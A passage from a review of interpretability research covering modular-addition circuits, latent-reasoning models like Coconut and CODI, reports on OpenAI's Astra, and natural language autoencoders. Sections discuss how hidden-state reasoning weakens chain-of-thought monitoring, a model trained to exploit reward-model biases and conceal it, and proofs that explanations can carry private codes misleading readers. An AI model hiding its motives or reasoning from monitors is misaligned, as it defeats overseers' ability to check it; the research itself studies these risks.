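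*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) then found a different method in a very similar network. This network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 2 + 4, 1 + 5 and 7 + 11 all make 6, and all three midpoints lie on the line from 3 to 9. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only needs to identify which line the midpoint is on. The paper calls this method the Pizza algorithm, because the areas around the lines look like slices, and calls the earlier one the Clock.

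The Pizza has a weakness that makes it detectable. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre of the circle, although the sums are 8 and 10. The score for a candidate answer is therefore

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c),

which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides. In a network whose attention weights were fixed and equal, this formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the output from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. A network with ordinary attention showed no such dependence on a − b, so Zhong and colleagues concluded that it used the Clock.

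In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two algorithms. They examined one trained network of each kind from the earlier study and hundreds of new ones. In both kinds, the inputs to the neurons after the attention layer formed the same flat disc, with over 99% of the variance in two directions, and the neurons' activity depended on a − b. They argue that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

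*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. In a network that adds modulo 59, for example, a neuron that responds strongly at one number also responds at numbers about four away. A group of such neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and combining groups with different spacings leaves only one candidate.

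The dispute is mostly about the middle of the computation. The cosine scores at the end still fit, but it is doubtful whether the network computes them by multiplying sines and cosines. The two original networks also differ. When Zhong and colleagues measured how similarly the output responded to small changes in each of the two inputs, the similarity was 99% in one network and 33% in the other. The networks could count as using two algorithms or two versions of one, depending partly on how much detail an algorithm includes, and the literature has not settled on an answer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still presents the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms, while noting the attempt to unify them. Barez and colleagues present the trigonometric identities as the algorithm that such networks learn.

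### Rules of thumb and a missing carry

The same problem arises with ordinary addition in large language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark explain it by rotation along a helix. Nikankin and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that models instead use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each favour answers that fit a simple pattern. For example, they classified one neuron as favouring results between 4 and 6 and results with the digits 005. The two accounts may be more compatible than they sound, because a neuron that favours every answer ending in 5 implements a heuristic but also responds with period 10, as a circle on the helix would.

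A model may not use a circle even when that seems the obvious method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B adds hours, days and months using ordinary base-10 addition, then converts the sum to a position in the cycle. To find the month six months after August, it would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and convert 14 to February, instead of moving round a circle of twelve months.

The method taught in schools doesn't fit well either. To add 27 and 64, people carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. If a model does the same, replacing its carry with the 0 from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations have not found a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that reliably has this effect. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) allowed a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a linear change to two of the coordinates, and the swap then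 worked well. But when they removed those two coordinates, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

The researchers explain this with two directions that the model doesn't normally connect. One, d, separates sums with a carry from sums without. Pushing the state along the other, s, raises or lowers the answer by ten. Suppose d is 1 with a carry and −1 without, while s is 0 in both cases. A map can use the coordinates d and v = s − d. The state for 27 + 64 then has d = 1 and v = −1. If we swap in d = −1 and hold v fixed, s becomes v + d = −2, and the answer drops by ten. The swap appears to change only the carry, but it also gives s a value that it had in neither run. The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature.

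The small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model ignores the carry, because other parts of the model could have compensated for the removal. But *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a separate search that also failed, which used rotations to look for a carry in four-digit sums. The swaps gave the predicted answer for only 1 of 64 new pairs of problems in one version of a model and 8 of 64 in another.

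### How far the choice can be narrowed

The most common reply to these results is to allow only simple maps. The next layer starts by multiplying the state by a matrix, so it can read linearly encoded information directly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found some support for this in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. During training, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's ability, while a flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. But allowing only simple maps could miss real variables that are encoded non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences this way, though as of 2025 they knew of no such variable in a pretrained large language model. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training non-linear maps with interchange interventions to look for such features.

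Simple maps don't rule out false matches either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues invented a grammar rule that no competent model follows, in which men take singular verbs and women take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Using the same slightly extended rotation, they still found a feature in Pythia 1B that seemed to implement the rule. They also proved that a linear map can always produce such a match if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar proof covers rotations, under stricter conditions.

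A second reply is to require the description to work on new inputs. This rules out the worst cases, such as the flexible map of Sutter, Minder and colleagues, which failed on sentences with names it had not been trained on. Geiger and colleagues hold that a valid explanation is good only if it also predicts new behaviour. For example, if a child judges pairs of faces by comparing the faces in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also be able to judge pairs of arrows. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables identified with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. However, the false grammar rule also worked on new sentences, because the directions for gender and for verb number are both general. The test therefore needs inputs that differ in kind from the original ones, as arrows differ from faces.

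Another useful test is whether a description predicts the effects of interventions that were not used to fit the map, such as removing the supposed carry. This test can reject a description that has passed every interchange intervention. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also moved states to many points in the plane of the two fitted coordinates and recorded how the output changed. For real subject-verb agreement, the states of singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

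Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share the same steps without naming the steps. They make variants of a model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on a task. If another model's hidden states are as similar to these variants as the original's are, the two models count as using the same method. The test distinguished six hand-built algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. However, the test requires knowing which parts are irrelevant and compares states by linear similarity, so it still relies on some of the same assumptions.

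None of these checks would distinguish the two versions of the XOR layer, except by appeal to the ReLU. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which posit different things but predict the same experimental results. If two descriptions agree on every input and intervention once translated, it is hard to see what would make only one correct. In the disagreements that matter for reasoning, the competing descriptions usually predict different results. For example, a model that looks up "eight" directly should respond differently to a changed "spider" than one that identifies the animal first.

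The swaps in the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 are also less likely to produce false matches than a trained alignment, because Gurnee and colleagues did not train the J-lens vectors to produce the expected answers.

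## Models trained to reason in their hidden states

In an ordinary language model, researchers have to guess which hidden states might be steps, and several guesses can fit the same network. In some newer models, the designers chose the steps in advance. They trained these models to compute in hidden states what other models write down, so each of these states is meant to replace some written text. If hidden states can replace written reasoning, the evidence should be clearest in these models.

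### Feeding a hidden state back into the model

An ordinary model passes its final result back to its first layer only as a written token. Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, passes back the hidden state itself. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, write the input at the k-th latent position, ℓ_k, as

z_k = h_final at position ℓ_k − 1,

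which is simply the final hidden state from the position before. The vectors z_k are often called latent tokens or continuous thoughts. After a fixed number of them, usually six in the experiments below, a marker switches the model back to writing and it gives its answer.

Coconut learns this in stages. Training starts with ordinary written solutions, then replaces the first written step with a latent vector, later the first two, and so on until no written steps remain. The loss covers only the text that is left, so it does not directly specify what a latent vector should contain.

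CODI uses the same loop, with a small extra network between each output and the next input, but its training is different. One model learns to solve each problem in two ways, as a teacher that writes out the steps and as a student that uses latent vectors. In simplified form, the loss is

L = L_teacher + L_student + λ·|h_student − h_teacher|

The teacher's term covers its steps and its answer, while the student's covers only the answer. The last term, weighted by λ, compares the teacher's and student's hidden states at the token just before the answer. It pushes the student towards the state that writing out the steps would have produced, but doesn't specify how the student reaches it. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) reports that CODI matched written reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 3.1 times fewer tokens.

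A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, does its extra work at a single position. It runs a block of layers F, feeds the result back into the same block and repeats this before it produces a token:

h_(r+1) = F(h_r)

A model that loops ten times through a block of four layers applies 40 layers in sequence but needs the weights of only four. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) describes a Google paper from 2025 in which a model that ran k layers L times performed almost as well as an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. Huginn, a research model also from 2025, applies the idea to language.

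Hierarchical reasoning models, or HRMs, keep two hidden states and update them at different speeds. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, give the updates as

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x), repeated T times
z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

where x is the encoded puzzle. The low-level state z_L changes several times for each change in the high-level state z_H. A set number of these cycles makes up a segment, after which the network reads its answer from z_H and either stops or continues, for up to 16 segments. The model has only 27 million parameters and fills in a whole grid at once, such as a Sudoku, instead of writing text.

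### Several branches in one vector

The most ambitious argument for latent reasoning is that a vector could represent several lines of reasoning at once, which written steps can't. Suppose a puzzle states that every A is a B, every A is a C, every B is a D and every C is an E, and asks whether A is an E. A written chain has to pick B or C, and if it picks B it must later go back. A vector could instead be the sum of a direction for B and a direction for C after one step, and the sum for D and E after two. With three options at each of four steps there are 81 paths, but four vectors could represent them all, as long as the directions remain distinguishable.

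*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) cites theoretical work by Zhu and colleagues and others showing that latent reasoning models can in principle solve problems of this kind more efficiently than models that write out their reasoning. Hao and colleagues also saw signs that Coconut represents several branches of a puzzle at once. When they projected its latent vectors onto the vocabulary, several branches had substantial probability early on, and in later vectors the probability was concentrated on one.

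Their test case was ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that ask which of two categories something belongs to. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication with GPT-2 small, Coconut got 98% right, compared with 74% for a model that wrote out its steps and 76% for one that answered immediately. This looks like a large benefit from searching in latent space.

But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe later cut the latent reasoning short on ProsQA and a similar dataset, PrOntoQA, Coconut and CODI almost always gave the same answer, even with no latent vectors at all. To find out where the advantage came from, they trained single models to answer immediately, after written steps or after latent vectors, so that all three methods had the same training. Coconut then did no better with its latent vectors than without them, and CODI's two scores were within 0.4 percentage points of each other. The advantage seems to come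 from training on solutions with steps. The models may still search while they read the puzzle, but they don't need the latent vectors to do it.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, looked for competing answers more directly. They took yes-or-no questions to which a model gave different answers on different attempts, and measured the smaller of the two probabilities at each latent step,

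SS = min(p_yes, p_no)

When they read the probabilities through the model's usual answer format, one answer dominated almost from the start. When they put the same latent vectors into a separate prompt designed for the purpose, both answers kept more support until the last step. So whether the branches coexist depends partly on the readout. The score also can't distinguish two lines of reasoning from ordinary uncertainty, since a model that is 60% sure of "yes" would score 0.4.

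### Accuracy rises while the reasoning drops out

Coconut might solve ProsQA without following the chain of categories at all. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested this throughout training. They made a small change to the facts in each puzzle that cut the path to the original answer and opened one to the other candidate. A search algorithm confirmed the new answer in 405 of 500 puzzles. Their measure of responsiveness is

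CFR = P(new answer on the changed puzzle | right answer on the original)

GPT-2's accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6% as Coconut's training replaced the second and third written steps, while its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The version that did best on validation puzzles had a responsiveness of 17%, compared with 73% for a model that wrote its steps. With CODI, responsiveness was near zero from the beginning and reached only 4%. The two methods differed in the same way on Llama 3.2 1B.

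To check whether the changed puzzles had just confused the models, Jin and colleagues used the same 345 puzzles to compare changes that altered the answer with changes that didn't. Late in training, Coconut was right 97% of the time when the answer stayed the same but only 21% when it changed. It could handle an edited puzzle but mostly kept its old answer when the correct one changed, as we would expect if it relied on some clue other than the path.

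They also tried delaying the replacement of the third step by six passes through the training data. Responsiveness stayed level during those passes and then fell, most of all for puzzles with exactly three steps, which had just lost their last written one. So the fall follows the removal of the text and isn't just a result of longer training.

One remedy was to train each latent vector to predict the first token of the category in the missing written step. This raised final responsiveness from 10% to 30% without reducing accuracy. Also mixing in examples from earlier stages gave 96% accuracy, but responsiveness was still only 28%. Training can apparently make the latent vectors contribute more to the answer, though still much less than the written steps do.

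These results don't carry over to every task. Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on two versions of the same school maths problems, one offering two possible answers and one requiring the model to produce the number. They then replaced all latent vectors with random noise of the same size. As training went on, this changed fewer answers in the two-choice version but more in the open version. The kind of answer a model has to give may matter as much as whether the subject is logic or maths. A wrong option can provide clues that are missing when the model has to calculate a number, although the two versions also used separately trained models.

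### How long a chain the vectors can hold

Arithmetic with a fixed rule makes the expected steps easier to check. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer transformer with CODI on problems that start from s₁ = x₁ and repeat

s_t = s_(t−1)·x_t + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate result is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which becomes 5 after subtracting 50. The answer is then 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. The logit lens showed the intermediate result at all six latent positions, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71.

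Liang and Pan then used activation patching to see which positions mattered. When they corrupted the second input, restoring the clean hidden state at the marker that begins the latent reasoning recovered every answer. Restoring it recovered about 80% of answers at the first latent position and at most about 70% at the second. It recovered none at later positions, although a readout could still find the intermediate result there. The model seems to compute the 5 almost at once and then carry copies that no longer affect the answer. The last input, 4, goes directly to the answer position by a separate route, and the model combines it with the 5 there.

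With three steps, both intermediate results appeared in the latent vectors. With four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results appeared, even in chains of 31 steps. Giving the model up to 20 latent positions didn't make more of them appear.

The choice of modulus suggests how the model could do the calculation without the early results. In arithmetic modulo 50, multiplying 3, 8 or 13 by 10 always gives 30, so the rest of the calculation is the same for all three. With a prime modulus, multiplying different values by the same nonzero number always gives different results, so the answer still depends on the whole chain. The table shows accuracy over chains of different lengths.

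| Modulus | Written steps | CODI | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 9% | 5% |
| 47 (prime) | 91% | 8% | 2% |
| 48 | 100% | 91% | 46% |
| 49 (7 × 7) | 100% | 20% | 9% |
| 50 | 100% | 44% | 26% |

49 fits the explanation well. It isn't prime, but only one in eight possible multipliers shares a factor with it, so the early results are rarely lost. With 41, the last intermediate result also disappeared from the latent vectors. CODI thus did well on long chains mainly when the answer could be found without the early results.

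This is evidence for short sequences of steps in latent vectors and against long ones, at least in a very small model. A model can also work in steps without latent vectors. Liang and Pan trained a three-layer transformer to answer immediately, and it formed each intermediate result as it read the next input. A five-layer version showed no such intermediate results, so the step-by-step method seems to depend on details of the network and its training.

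### Reading a solution from the latent vectors

Ordinary word problems can be solved in more than one way. In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. The expected solution computes 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. When they projected Coconut's latent vectors onto the vocabulary, 30, 40 and 70 appeared among the top-ranked tokens, in that order.

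To test this on a large scale, they searched backwards from the answer, looking for each number among the ten most likely tokens at an earlier position. They counted a solution as found only if every step appeared and each step's inputs came before its result. In GPT-2 with Coconut, they found the standard solution for 54% of correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and allowing numbers to come directly from the question raised it to 93%.

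The other three models (GPT-2 with CODI and Llama 3.2 1B with either method) reached 65–71% on the most lenient count, but only 8–17% when the vectors also had to contain the numbers used to calculate the results, so these models mostly stored the results. The search found a solution taken from a different problem only 2–8% of the time, even with five attempts, so it wasn't finding patterns in arbitrary lists of numbers.

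The models also had a valid solution in their vectors for 24–36% of the problems they got wrong. In those cases, an incorrect solution was usually more prominent.

Searching only for known solutions would miss unexpected ones, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe built candidate steps from the numbers they found and tested each step by changing the question. If a vector supposedly holds 10 × 3 = 30, changing the 3 to a 4 should make it hold 40. For GPT-2 with Coconut, they could assemble a complete solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass at least one of three such tests, and for 67% if each had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. Llama 3.2 1B with Coconut produced far fewer verifiable solutions than GPT-2.

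These tests are better than a plain readout because the decoded number has to follow from the numbers in the question. But they change the prompt, not the latent vectors, so they don't show that the answer depends on what the vectors contain. The solutions may also be readable because both methods use written solutions in training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model that learned latent reasoning without written solutions could be much harder to read.

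Chang and colleagues reported a close match between latent vectors and written reasoning in larger models. They grouped the vectors into blocks, one for each written step, and trained a linear map to predict the hidden state at the end of each step from its block. The map raised the cosine similarity by 0.61 over using the vectors unchanged. However, hidden states from different problems often point in similar directions, so learning the average direction could raise the score considerably. Decoding the vectors into words is a more specific test, and the most likely token was right 38% of the time.

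They also trained a function to decrease from each latent position to the next, and found that it did so in 99% of chains. They interpret this as a steady descent towards a solution, but a function that had learned only to recognise position would also decrease at each step.

### Removing and replacing the vectors

If latent vectors carry the reasoning, changing them should change the answer. Li and colleagues set each of the six vectors to zero, one at a time, in Coconut and CODI models based on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. On school maths, this changed around 10–20% of answers in several of the models, and sometimes more. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The middle vectors often had the largest effect, and stronger base models were less affected.

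When Li and colleagues changed one of the vectors and measured how the model's support for the right answer shifted at each later step, the strongest effects often skipped the steps in between. In Coconut, they often went directly from an early vector to the last. In models that wrote their reasoning, they mostly went from one step to the next. A model may still be reasoning when effects skip steps, since the 30 minutes in Carmen's problem are needed for the final sum and not for the sudokus. But the skips mean the order of the vectors can't be taken as the order of a solution.

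Setting a vector to zero also creates an input the model never normally receives. When Jin and colleagues replaced all the latent vectors of a Llama model trained with CODI on ProsQA, zeros changed 37% of its answers, while noise of the normal size changed only 1.4%. Some of the effect of zeroing may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of information in the vectors.

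Replacing the vectors with those from another problem avoids this difficulty, because the model receives vectors of a familiar kind. Chang and colleagues compared several changes.

| What the researchers changed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Removed all latent vectors | 10.7% |
| Kept only the first vector | 8.7% |
| Turned an early vector towards an answer | 21.5% |
| Adjusted an early vector to favour the right answer | 24.1% |
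| Put in all the latent vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
| Put in the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the early vectors are critical and that the whole sequence acts as a transferable plan, but the results in the table suggest otherwise. Vectors from another problem changed only 2.5% of the model's answers, far fewer than they should have if the model depended on latent vectors as it depends on text. Edits aimed at an answer had larger effects. They show that deliberate changes to the vectors can influence the output, but not what the vectors contribute without edits. Similar edits intended to improve the models raised accuracy by less than two percentage points.

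These findings seem to conflict with those of Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who recovered readable solutions and found that models need at least some latent vectors for school maths. This is partly because decoding and replacement test different things, as in the base-digit networks. Model size probably also matters. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used models with 124 million and about 1 billion parameters, while Chang and colleagues used models with 3 to 8 billion, which could presumably solve more of the problems while reading them. The decline in sensitivity that Li and colleagues saw in stronger base models is consistent with this explanation. To settle the matter, researchers would have to change a single decoded result, for example from 30 to 36, and see whether the answer changes from 70 to 76.

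### One state that improves with each pass

Hierarchical reasoning models (HRMs) provide better evidence that successive hidden states refine one answer than that each state reaches a separate conclusion. Rodrigues and Kang compared an HRM with other networks on very hard Sudokus. Networks that reprocessed the puzzle got closer to the solution over 16 passes, while those without this kind of repetition still had more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong. An ordinary transformer with a single repeated state solved slightly more puzzles than the HRM, so the repetition mattered more than the two-level design.

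In Sudoku, the high-level state seems to hold the evolving solution. Copying a later version of this state into an earlier pass slightly improved the result, and copying an earlier version into a later pass made it worse. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the state with one from another puzzle, the output moved towards that puzzle and even overwrote some of the original puzzle's given digits. The state therefore contains information about a particular grid, and the network uses that information.

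On mazes, by contrast, from the fourth step on, replacing the low-level state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step, when the network reads its output from that state. The same design thus stores its working solution in different states for different puzzles, and we can't tell which from the labels "high-level" and "low-level".

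Linear probes did not reveal this difference. Probes on either state classified whether a maze path was valid, with 96% accuracy for the high-level state and 92% for the low-level one. They also detected broken Sudoku rules about 88% of the time. But removing the probes' directions did no more harm than removing random directions.

A sparse autoencoder did not isolate the important parts either. Removing its 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.4. The HRM's usual training adjusts the weights using only its last updates, which might have prevented clear features from forming. Rodrigues and Kang therefore trained another version using more of its intermediate steps. Removing features from this version lowered accuracy by almost 30 points, but removing the most active ones still had no more effect than removing random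 ones.

They conclude that the network spreads its computation over the whole state. Other explanations are possible, because the most active features need not be the most useful, and a network may store the same information in several directions. The gradual improvement of the grid doesn't rule out reasoning steps either, since a person who fills in one forced digit after another also gets steadily closer to the solution. The experiments don't show whether the HRM fills in cells in an order that the rules of Sudoku would justify.

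### Reports about OpenAI's Astra

The models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, and most are much smaller. Whether a leading commercial model reasons this way became a public question in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. "Neuralese" means reasoning in a form that people can't read.

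OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and that OpenAI referred further questions to this statement. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that OpenAI does use recurrence in part of the model. Kahn adds that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the use of recurrence to keep the model's reasoning legible. A few days after Astra's release, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still referred to "architecture rumors".

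OpenAI has publicly stated a limit on the depth, and according to Kahn, its researchers have acknowledged some looping. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. The September accounts don't establish which layers repeat, how many times, or whether harder problems get more loops.

The limit on Astra's depth is more informative than the word "looped", because repeated layers add depth just as separate ones do. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, it still has to write down intermediate results in long calculations. Reece (2026), in *Astra*, describes the design as running information through the same block several times. Unlike Coconut, this design doesn't require the model to replace its written chain of thought with a series of vectors.

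Safety researchers are concerned because companies monitor written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Several of the researchers Kahn cites worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. In a post that Reece quotes, Pachocki agreed that monitoring is becoming more fragile but said the reasons were "not contingent on architecture changes".

OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, which introduces and translates Raschka's article. Raschka sees no evidence that looping is the cause and thinks that better models write less because they make fewer mistakes. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to perform about as well, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable. This shows that a short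 chain of thought need not mean hidden steps, but it doesn't rule them out in Astra. Fewer mistakes and more work per token would both shorten the text, so OpenAI would have to compare equally capable models trained with and without loops to separate the two effects.

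## Turning hidden states into explanations of an output

The hidden state that held 42 partway through calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 was a step in the calculation, but it is a list of thousands of numbers, which doesn't explain the output to a user. The user needs a description of the state in words, evidence that the description is true, and an account of why the state led to this output rather than another. For example, "The model represented an animal with legs" could be readable and true without explaining why the model answered "eight" rather than "six".

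Because the Jacobian lens gives only single words, several groups have trained language models to describe hidden states in sentences or to answer questions about them.

### Describing a state and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, compresses a hidden state into a few short paragraphs of English and then rebuilds the state from them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. The method works as follows:

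1. The researchers run the model on a text and save its hidden state h at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbaliser, receives a prompt that asks for a description, with h in place of one word's vector. It writes a description z.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads z without seeing h or the original text, and produces an estimate ĥ of the hidden state.
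4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance |h − ĥ|², and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make this distance small.

Untrained copies produced nonsense because models do not normally receive a late hidden state in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 generated from each text, as guesses at what a language model would be thinking at the end of it. During later training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style of these summaries. Nothing else in the method requires the output to be readable English or a true description.

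The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average hidden state. If always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries alone.

The descriptions also became more informative during training on five tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five, so a harder test is whether NLAs can reveal what a model hides. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access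 to the training data, an automated auditor found this motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools.

### Why a false description can score well

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that reconstruction tests only whether a description identifies the hidden state. A shelf mark similarly lets a librarian fetch the right book without describing its contents.

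Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns this into a proof. Suppose the verbaliser exchanged "Texas" and "California" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor exchanged them back before using the text. More generally, let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts. Writing AV for the verbaliser and AR for the reconstructor,

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h)),

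so the rebuilt vector and the score stay the same, while a human reader now learns the wrong state. No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a reader learns the truth.

The proof does not show whether trained NLAs use such private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found private codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial tasks. The reconstructor came to depend on false wording, most of which a separately trained reconstructor could not use.

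A description can also score well by getting only the gist right. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from an NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B with a false alternative, and only about 2% of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because a related check detected topics known to be in the hidden state only 28% of the time. Still, masking the content words ruined the reconstruction and paraphrasing did not, which suggests the score depends mainly on the general subject.

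*How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two NLAs for the same model, one trained from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Their final FVEs were 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge model rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims as true of the text and only 0.7% of the second's. The false summaries still usually quoted the last word correctly, which may explain much of why the two FVEs were so close. An NLA that began from only the last paragraph of each summary, which was about the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

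Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is more accurate, although its FVE is only 0.61. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme are true, compared with only 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details.

To test how much a reader can learn from such descriptions, Denamganaï wrote a short true account of a conversation and changed one or two claims in it to make false versions. A language model then tried to pick the true account using only the NLA's description. On a scale where 0% is the judge's performance with a description from another conversation and 100% is perfect ranking, the judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and 26% for Gemma 3 12B. It scored almost 100% when given the conversation itself. When the wrong accounts came from other conversations, most methods that used Qwen's descriptions or hidden states scored between 58% and 74%. The descriptions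 carry enough information to identify the conversation the model was reading, but too little to distinguish a true account of it from a slightly false one.

### Where invented details come from

The verbaliser is a language model, so it can add plausible but invented details to a correct theme. Given a text on Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a source that the text did not mention. Such a detail is more dangerous than nonsense because it fits the context.

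A reader can check claims about the text against the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce false claims by rewarding true ones. Giving the reward only during the last 50 training steps improved accuracy substantially, but giving it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. In both cases, the reward covers only claims that a judge can check against the text, so a verbaliser that has learned to describe texts accurately may still invent a motive.

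A description of a hidden state may be true without depending on how the model processed the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests this by giving the describing model the original text instead of the hidden state. On some tasks, the hidden state added nothing. Researchers therefore look for information that the text does not state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models that hint at a secret word without saying it, but a clever reader might guess the word from the hints. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the difference between the hidden states of such a model and those of the original model, which should remove much of what the text alone contributes. This method recovered the word for most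 of the models.

Bazzani and Mossing found another case in which descriptions helped. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of its own hidden states than with the text. The model apparently represents things that it fails to report when asked directly. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the text alone, so the descriptions revealed nothing that a good reader could not find in the text.

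### Testing claims about the model itself

Claims about what a model plans or suspects need a different kind of test. In the rhyme about a carrot, NLA descriptions mentioned a rabbit before Opus 4.6 began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout one description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the hidden state. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into vectors that change the model's output. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, because adding "mouse" might produce the mouse rhyme whether or not the model had planned to use "rabbit".

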